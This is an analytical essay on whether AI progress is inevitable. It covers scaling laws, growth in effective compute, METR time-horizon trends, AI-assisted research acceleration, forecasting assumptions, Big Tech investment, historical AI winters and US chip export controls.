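Critics often say that talk of inevitability serves the people who use it. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that AI companies need such talk to raise money, since investors want to back a certainty. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, that a few interests hold most of the power over technological choices and find it convenient when people don't notice that those choices exist.

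According to jodi7768, the word "inevitable" combines the claims that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should speed it up. Inevitability alone would be no reason to hurry, since death is inevitable too and people still try to postpone it. Barnett and colleagues make all three claims, but they argue for the last two separately, mainly from the medical cures and material abundance they expect. Those benefits would be a reason to hurry even if full automation were avoidable.

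A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from being believed, as when a roofer who wants work says that a roof leaks. But the claim is worth little as testimony if the person would probably have made it either way. Suppose the founders of an automation company would call automation inevitable with probability 0.95 if it were, and 0.90 if it weren't. A listener who thought inevitability was 50% likely should move only to about 51% after hearing them say it. Their arguments can still be judged on the evidence. For example, anyone can check whether two people discovered the same aluminium process in 1886. Opponents have interests too, since academics who study social choices in technology would have less to study if there were no such choices.

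The claim that a technology is inevitable can help make itself true. Suppose a company needs $10 billion to build a system, and ten investors will each put in $1 billion if they expect the other nine to do so. If they all believe the system is inevitable, they invest and the company builds it. If they all doubt it, the company can't raise the money. Either belief turns out to be correct, so building the system wouldn't show that it had been inevitable. Semiconductor firms did something similar when they used Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, as a shared target for planning.

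## What scaling trends predict and what they assume

AI laboratories plan with scaling laws much as chip makers planned with Moore's law. Before paying to train a large model, a laboratory trains a series of much smaller ones, fits an equation to their errors, and uses it to predict how well the large model will do. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. These regular results don't fix the whole trajectory, because the equation only predicts what a laboratory gets for its computation, and progress also depends on somebody supplying that computation.

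### What computation buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. It has this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error, or loss, in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the values the model learns in training, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much error comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly that error falls as N and D grow.

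Hoffmann's team published the wrong constants, because their fitting software stopped before it had found the best ones. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the team's graphs and fitted the equation again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants imply that a laboratory should use about 70 training tokens for each parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for their main model, Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, three of the four people who made the correction, later founded Mechanize.

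Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the equation gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times as much computation, and its loss would be 1.886. The part of the loss above E would fall by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. A model with loss L typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L, so this probability would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%. It could never exceed 16.2%, however large the model and dataset were.

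These differences look tiny, yet models with slightly lower losses can do far more. The equation doesn't predict which new abilities they will have. It also contains no date. If the computation in the largest training run grows g-fold a year, a 100-fold increase takes

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. That is about three years if g is 4.5 and more than eleven if g is 1.5. The scaling law is the same in both cases, while g depends on what laboratories can afford and decide to buy.

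Even with the same amount of computation, laboratories can get different results depending on how they use it. An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, favoured making models bigger over giving them more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By the corrected equation, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with about 40% less computation. That figure is rough, since GPT-3 used different training data from Hoffmann's models. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced the disagreement between the two laws to details of method, such as whether to count all of a model's parameters. Several laboratories thus built oversized models for about two years, partly because of a measurement problem. A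 determinist can reasonably point out that other researchers found the mistake fairly quickly.

Predictions far beyond the data are also less reliable than the close fit suggests. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified equation and compares it with Hoffmann's on a large set of training runs. The modified equation's errors were about half as large as Hoffmann's within the range of the data, but hardly any smaller for the predictions furthest beyond it.

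### Where the computation comes from

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It has three factors:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when researchers can train an equally good model with half the computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects growth estimates, many of them from Epoch AI. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold a year. Epoch AI has separately estimated that hardware delivers about 30% more computation per dollar each year. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, spending therefore has to grow about 3.5-fold.

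| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | 48% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 42% |
| Effective compute | about 13.5-fold | 100% |

The shares compare logarithms because the factors multiply. Their accuracy depends on the underlying estimates, and the estimate for algorithms is the weakest. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, which would raise its share to 60%. Data on training computation have also been scarce since 2024 because laboratories rarely publish them.

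The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of computation, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. If better algorithms count the same as more computation, 13.5-fold annual growth should add about 17 points a year. The best score has risen by 14 points a year. If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, the predicted rise would be about 25 points, so the lower estimate of algorithmic progress fits better.

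Like spending, algorithmic progress is partly under people's control. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research and development computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore grown while firms rapidly increased spending on improving it. Some of the gains also appear only in large models. A study by Hans Gundlach and others found progress of about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the best models but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

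### How far the capability trends can stretch

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The last column below shows what a horizon of one working week would become after two years at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time | One-week horizon after two years |
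|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 weeks |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 300 weeks |

In November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about a week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the update by Kinniment and colleagues puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 100 weeks by late 2028. The same kind of chart can therefore support forecasts from three months to six years of work, depending on which years of data the forecaster extrapolates from. The faster rates are more recent, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they are based on fewer models.

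The trend also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. This is partly why it later warned about values above 16 hours. The chart could still show that the newest models were very capable, but not whether they were on the trend line or well above it.

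Time horizons for individual models are even less certain. In a note on these limits, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. It added that horizons vary by orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark chart predict. This makes the benchmark a poor guide to when AI will do whole jobs, though it doesn't refute the benchmark trend, because four months is a short period and real tasks change as people learn what to delegate.

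The gap partly reflects a choice about which capabilities to develop. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Laboratories have funded the training that works best on tasks like METR's. If they had put the same effort into slower, more subjective feedback, METR's trend would probably be less steep and some other trend steeper.

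### What keeps a trend straight

A smooth trend doesn't show that the outcome is independent of people's choices. The number of June weddings can be forecast, for example, even though couples choose when to marry. Testing for independence requires finding a case where people's choices changed for reasons unrelated to the trend and checking whether the trend changed too.

Past smoothness also doesn't show how long a trend will last. METR fits an exponential curve to its horizons because it has seen no slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR notes that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the eventual ceiling.

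Moore's law is the best-documented example of a trend that people deliberately sustained. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that for decades. MacKenzie argued in "Economic and Sociological Explanation of Technical Change" (1992) that patterns like this persist partly because engineers expect them to. A chip maker that believes its rivals will double their components in two years plans to do the same, and would lose customers if it aimed lower.

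From the early 1990s, American chip makers wrote these expectations into a shared roadmap, which later became international. It set out, up to 15 years ahead, how small chip features should be and what equipment each step would need. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers could see where to direct their research. Firms also tried to beat the timetable, and in the late 1990s they shortened the interval between generations of chips from about three years to two, which they couldn't have done if physics had fixed the dates.

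The steady growth in chip density depended on a steep rise in research effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If firms had kept the same number of researchers, progress would presumably have slowed long ago.

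Still, a shared target works only if it is physically achievable. Smaller transistors were faster and cheaper for many years, so sales of each generation of chips could fund the next. No roadmap could have made airliners twice as fast every two years. Competition also made the target hard for any single firm to ignore, as Dafoe's theory would predict. Moore's law is therefore good evidence that people can set the pace of a technology within physical limits, but weaker evidence that any one of them could have chosen a much slower pace.

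### Time or experience

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a different pattern in 1936. He found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time total production doubled. Moore's law, which people often apply to costs as well, makes them depend only on time. With c for cost, t for time and Q for the total number of units that anyone has made so far, the two laws are

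Moore: c = c₀ · e^(−mt)

Wright: c = k · Q^(−w)

The constants m and w set how fast costs fall, while c₀ and k set the starting level. If Q grows at a steady rate g, so that Q = Q₀ · e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

c = k · Q₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with m equal to wg. As long as production grows exponentially, the two laws fit the same data equally well, and a forecaster who assumes that growth will continue can use either. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared forecasts for 62 technologies in "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013) and found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind.

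The laws predict different costs when people change how much they buy. Suppose a device costs $100 and total production has been doubling every two years, so both laws predict a 20% fall in cost every two years. The table shows its predicted cost ten years later.

| Total production from now on | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | $33 | $100 | $57 |
| Doubles every two years | $33 | $33 | $33 |
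| Doubles every year | $33 | $11 | $19 |

A country can wait for the price to fall and lose nothing if Moore's law is right, because the price then falls with time regardless of how much anyone produces. Under Wright's law the price falls only as cumulative production grows, so it stays at $100 if everybody waits.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. In peacetime, falling costs also increase sales, so a link between production and cost does not show which caused the other. But the US government ordered weapons because it was at war, and hardly because they had become cheaper. Wartime production also rose and then fell, according to a summary from INET Oxford, so experience and time did not increase in step as they usually do. The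 team concluded that experience and time had contributed about equally to lower costs, which corresponds to the last column of the table.

The result is a serious problem for the idea that technology improves at its own speed. By this estimate, about half of the improvement came from people making more of the product. The other half may also depend on choice, because "time" in such a study includes everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units a factory had made, such as government-funded research.

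It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Ships and aircraft were built in large numbers, while a laboratory trains only a few of its largest models each year. AI chips are a closer match because factories make millions of them, but by the earlier estimates, gains in computation per dollar account for only about a tenth of the growth in effective compute. The study also measured costs over a few years, not how soon a new capability appeared. It supports the claim that large orders can bring prices down sooner, but does not show whether more orders would have produced the transformer earlier.

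### Whether AI research could drive itself

So far people have had to keep increasing the inputs to AI research. That could change if AI systems did enough of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This is a much stronger condition than AI being useful to researchers. In their model, it holds if

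r × u × s > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is set at 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability, s, is 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index is u, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

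For example, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. But researchers have then used up some of the easier ideas, so in this model they need twice as much effort to keep progress going at the same rate. If each point adds 15% to their effort, 4.5 points roughly double it, and the process can barely sustain itself. If each point adds only 9%, their effort rises by about 47%, and the laboratory has to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

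The 9% is a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had no clear effect. For the comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 compounded increases of 9% make a fourfold gain. They think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the average effect was probably below the threshold.

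However, an average can hide a rising trend. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight about 15.5%, the total would also be fourfold, and the process would have crossed the threshold by the end. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing. Their calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the latest models.

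Between August and October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were slightly lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7-fold.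 METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

Employees gave much larger estimates in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even an honest answer of 12 could be consistent with METR's estimate. If a researcher does half of a project 12 times as fast but can't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

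The pace of progress can double without the process being self-sustaining. If AI assistance doubles a laboratory's research effort once and later models add nothing more, progress speeds up at first, then slows again as ideas become harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-sustaining process. More money alone can cause fast growth, and a delay between building a better AI model and using it in research can hide a process that already sustains itself.

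Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration. If training has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency less than doubles. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Its measure mainly covers work with checkable answers, and the earlier rate of progress it used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

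The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy. But if it is right about the effect, its rivals were not about to find the same methods on their own, and what one laboratory publishes can change the pace of the others.

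People would still have decisions to make if AI could do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, and they note that firms might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Someone would also have to allocate chips to the AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which reflected a decision about how to use scarce hardware.

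A self-sustaining process would leave less time to make decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR published that judgment on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to the Indian Express.

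### What forecasters assume about policy

Forecasters who work from these trends often publish a date without making clear what they expect governments to do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes in its 2026 forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates are therefore estimates of how soon a capability could arrive if nobody deliberately slows down.

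The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts what will actually happen, so each expert has to allow for regulation, war and public opposition. But the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence assumes that it arrives before 2100, so the date excludes any future in which governments prevent it until then. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when a system will pass a published set of tests, and the site scores them on the result. Forecasters who ignore politics would therefore lose points if a treaty delayed such a system by five years.

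These differences can look like disagreements about AI. Suppose that two forecasters both give a capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments leave AI alone and a 10% chance if they restrict it. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of restrictions and the second thinks there is a 50% chance. Their overall forecasts are

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

A third forecaster who shares their view of the technology but assumes no restrictions would publish 60%. A reader who saw only the final numbers would probably think the second forecaster was sceptical about AI.

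The wording of a forecast can hide a similar assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that some AI system "could autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. His forecast is about ability, so it could come true even if every laboratory kept people in charge of the work. Zvi expects very fast progress and thinks it will probably end badly, but he says the laboratories could choose to stop.

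A conditional forecast is harder to test. If governments restrict AI and a capability then fails to appear by the date that the AI Futures Project gives, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition was not met. That is reasonable, but somebody can nearly always find a new law or a cancelled data centre to blame for a missed date. Forecasters could prevent most of these excuses by stating beforehand which events would count as a slowdown and how long a delay each would explain.

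## How funding and government policy change the pace

The delay that a new law or a cancelled data centre would cause depends on how much of AI's progress comes from spending, and on how easily people could stop supplying the money. AI investment works as a loop. A more capable model brings in revenue and raises hopes of more, so boards and investors supply capital. Laboratories use that capital to buy the chips and data centres they need to train the next model.

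### Who keeps the loop going

Much of the capital passes through Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that together they spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion over the whole year.

Cloud revenue is growing quickly too. According to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, a German guide for investors, Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the quarter, 39% more than a year before. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. These figures include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

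These quarterly results are unaudited, as is normal for quarterly results in the US, and the spending plans may change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are even harder to check. They are usually reported as run rates, which project a recent month's sales over a full year, and the figures often come from unnamed sources. Some of the money also returns to the companies it came from, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in laboratories that then rent their computers.

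*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish review of the four companies' accounts, found that they invested 93% more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, new capacity should grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.93 × 1.3), which matches the rate that Bogaart and colleagues reported. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so they have probably been taking a rising share of all AI computing, which can't continue indefinitely.

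The step from computation to capability is the closest to automatic, since scaling laws predict much of it. Customers could stop paying for better models, but there are so many customers that their total spending is fairly predictable. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of the 180 senior technology executives surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budget.

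At Alphabet and Meta, a few people decide how much revenue to reinvest. In October Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares fell by 12.3% in a day, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. But it kept its plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Alphabet's two founders hold roughly half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's. Other shareholders who want less spending can sell their shares, but they have little chance of outvoting these founders.

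Those few people are now losing some of their independence because the companies can no longer pay for everything themselves. According to the Turkish review, the four companies' operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they invested in the first nine months of 2025. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion, and Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares. PYMNTS reports that in the latest quarter the same four companies and Oracle invested $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending.

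LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Lenders and new investors would have to supply the difference. In the bank's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

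A determinist can answer that lenders follow returns, so somebody will finance AI if it keeps earning money. This is probably true over ten years. Over one or two years, lenders can get scared off by events unrelated to AI, such as a recession or a war, and a company can't pay for chips now with revenue it expects in 2030.

Governments also affect the loop through taxes. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21%, a $100 server saves its owner $21 in tax at once, instead of $4.20 a year for five years. With interest at 8%, the earlier saving is worth about $3 more. That is too little to turn a bad investment into a good one, but the earlier deduction gives companies more cash when they are short of it.

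### What a spending freeze would do

Suppose that training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Then laboratories stop increasing their spending. They still buy as many dollars' worth of computation as before, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much every year. If algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. In logarithms, growth falls to 53% of its former rate:

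ln 4.2 / ln 15 = 0.53

Rising spending therefore accounts for about half of the pace in this example. But the calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without it. That is doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need computation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes this effect. It has two equations:

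Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training computation, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computation that researchers use for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run

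growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If computation grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues note that computation and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that the two rates must be proportional. If the growth rate of computation halves, the horizon's does too.

The freeze slows progress much more if algorithmic progress depends on growth in computation. If computation grows 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, its logarithmic growth rate falls to 21% of its former value (ln 1.4 / ln 5). If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, it drops from threefold to about 1.26-fold a year.

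| Case | Computation per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| Spending freezes, algorithms don't slow | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years |
| Spending freezes, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4-fold | 1.26-fold | 1.8-fold | 8.1 years |

If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would double every seven and a half months in the second case and every 19 months in the third.

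The truth probably lies between these two, because researchers' work also contributes to progress. When Whitfill and colleagues include staff in the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. On the same figures, if budgets were frozen but laboratories kept hiring at OpenAI's recent rate, the horizon would still grow about 31% as fast as before, though laboratories with frozen budgets might well stop hiring.

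### Comparing the estimates

Whitfill's team tested part of their forecasting model on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in how much computation went into them. On a logarithmic chart, their time horizons rose with computation in roughly a straight line, as the forecasting model requires, with some levelling off among the largest. The team doesn't consider this evidence decisive. If the levelling off is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays than those in the main forecast.

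That forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, reported by The Information in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

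The forecast's dates are outdated. It started from a doubling time of seven months, but by November 2026 the doubling time was about four months and the best models had a time horizon of about a week. At that rate, they would reach a one-month horizon in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.

The rule also fits poorly with the fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four, which means that the horizon's growth rate rose by 75%. If computation had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing about 17-fold a year to explain this, and nothing suggests that it did. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI's own help with research is a likelier cause. The model is designed to exclude that possibility, since it assumes that computation limits algorithmic research.

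The rule is a poor guide to how fast AI can speed up, but it may still be a fair guide to what a cut would do. AI systems that help with research need chips to run, and so do the experiments they propose.

Other estimates predict a milder effect. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that limits on computation would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the level an older trend gives for 2030 will arrive between 2030 and 2032. It predicts that cost will then slow scaling further, since a five-gigawatt data-centre campus would cost about $200 billion.

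SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Whether it does will depend on investors still wanting to fund it.

### Did funding cuts cause the AI winters?

Governments have cut AI funding before. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that most AI research had fallen far short of its promises. The council then cut its support for AI at all but a few universities. American funders also became stricter that decade. The Pentagon's research agency, for example, ended a five-year programme on speech recognition in 1976 and did not fund the next stage. Historians refer to the lean years that followed as an AI winter.

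AI research had fallen short of expectations before its funding was cut. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Lighthill's main technical criticism was that programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A program that considers ten options at each step has ten billion sequences to examine over ten steps, and a trillion over twelve.

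The cuts may still have prolonged the stagnation. But if they had been its main cause, AI should have advanced much faster in countries that cut less. The United States kept spending far more than Britain, and its researchers produced some useful programs in the 1970s, such as a Stanford system that diagnosed infections, but they ran into the same general problem.

Computers in 1973 were too slow for the methods that eventually worked. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A large research computer of 1973 did very roughly half a million a second, so the same training would have taken about 30,000 years. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, a budget ten times as large brings a result forward by less than seven years. No plausible AI budget in 1973 could have made up the four decades between then and AlexNet.

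Money had more effect on who did the work and where. Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built AlexNet with him, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, found little support for neural networks in Britain and moved to California. Britain resumed large-scale AI funding in 1983, mainly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme. Dafoe's theory would predict this response to Japan, but Britain had still gone a decade without such funding.

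A second AI winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, which follow rules taken from human specialists, and found them expensive to keep up to date. The market for the special computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, once ordinary workstations could do the job. Government funding then fell too. Research on neural networks made important progress in the same years, including LeCun's work on handwriting, so the winter was partly a change of direction.

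A comparable cut in the late 2020s would probably slow progress far more. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers kept getting cheaper whatever happened to AI, because banks, armies and households were buying them. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips. If they bought fewer, they would lose the growth that comes from higher spending, and chip makers would have less money to develop the next generation.

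### US export controls on chips

The US attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China is the closest thing to a test of what a government can do. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the rules up to 2025. The later changes appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report.

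| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and covers more chips |
| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | It stops presuming that it will refuse licences for the more powerful H200, and reviews each case |
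| May 2026 | It confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences too |
| November 2026 | It restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

The same administration loosened the rules in January and tightened them in November, although little about the chips had changed, so the reversal was not driven by technology.

The November rule is meant to close a gap that had always let Chinese companies rent the best chips in Malaysia, even though they could not buy them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left the gap open deliberately, to monitor Chinese companies and keep customers for American cloud firms. The Korea Times instead blames inaction, saying that the Commerce Department promised a new global rule in early 2025 and then did nothing for a year and a half.

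Data centres now need a licence to provide a Chinese-owned company with more than a set amount of computing power. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, gives the limit as 12 million on the scale the US uses for chips. One Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. A company with that many would need about two years to train a model as large as GPT-4. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American-owned companies and for the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

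### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

China also gets computing power by renting remote access to chips. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access would make up about 24% of China's total computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, a former OpenAI researcher claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's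 banned Blackwell chips. The post doesn't establish whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

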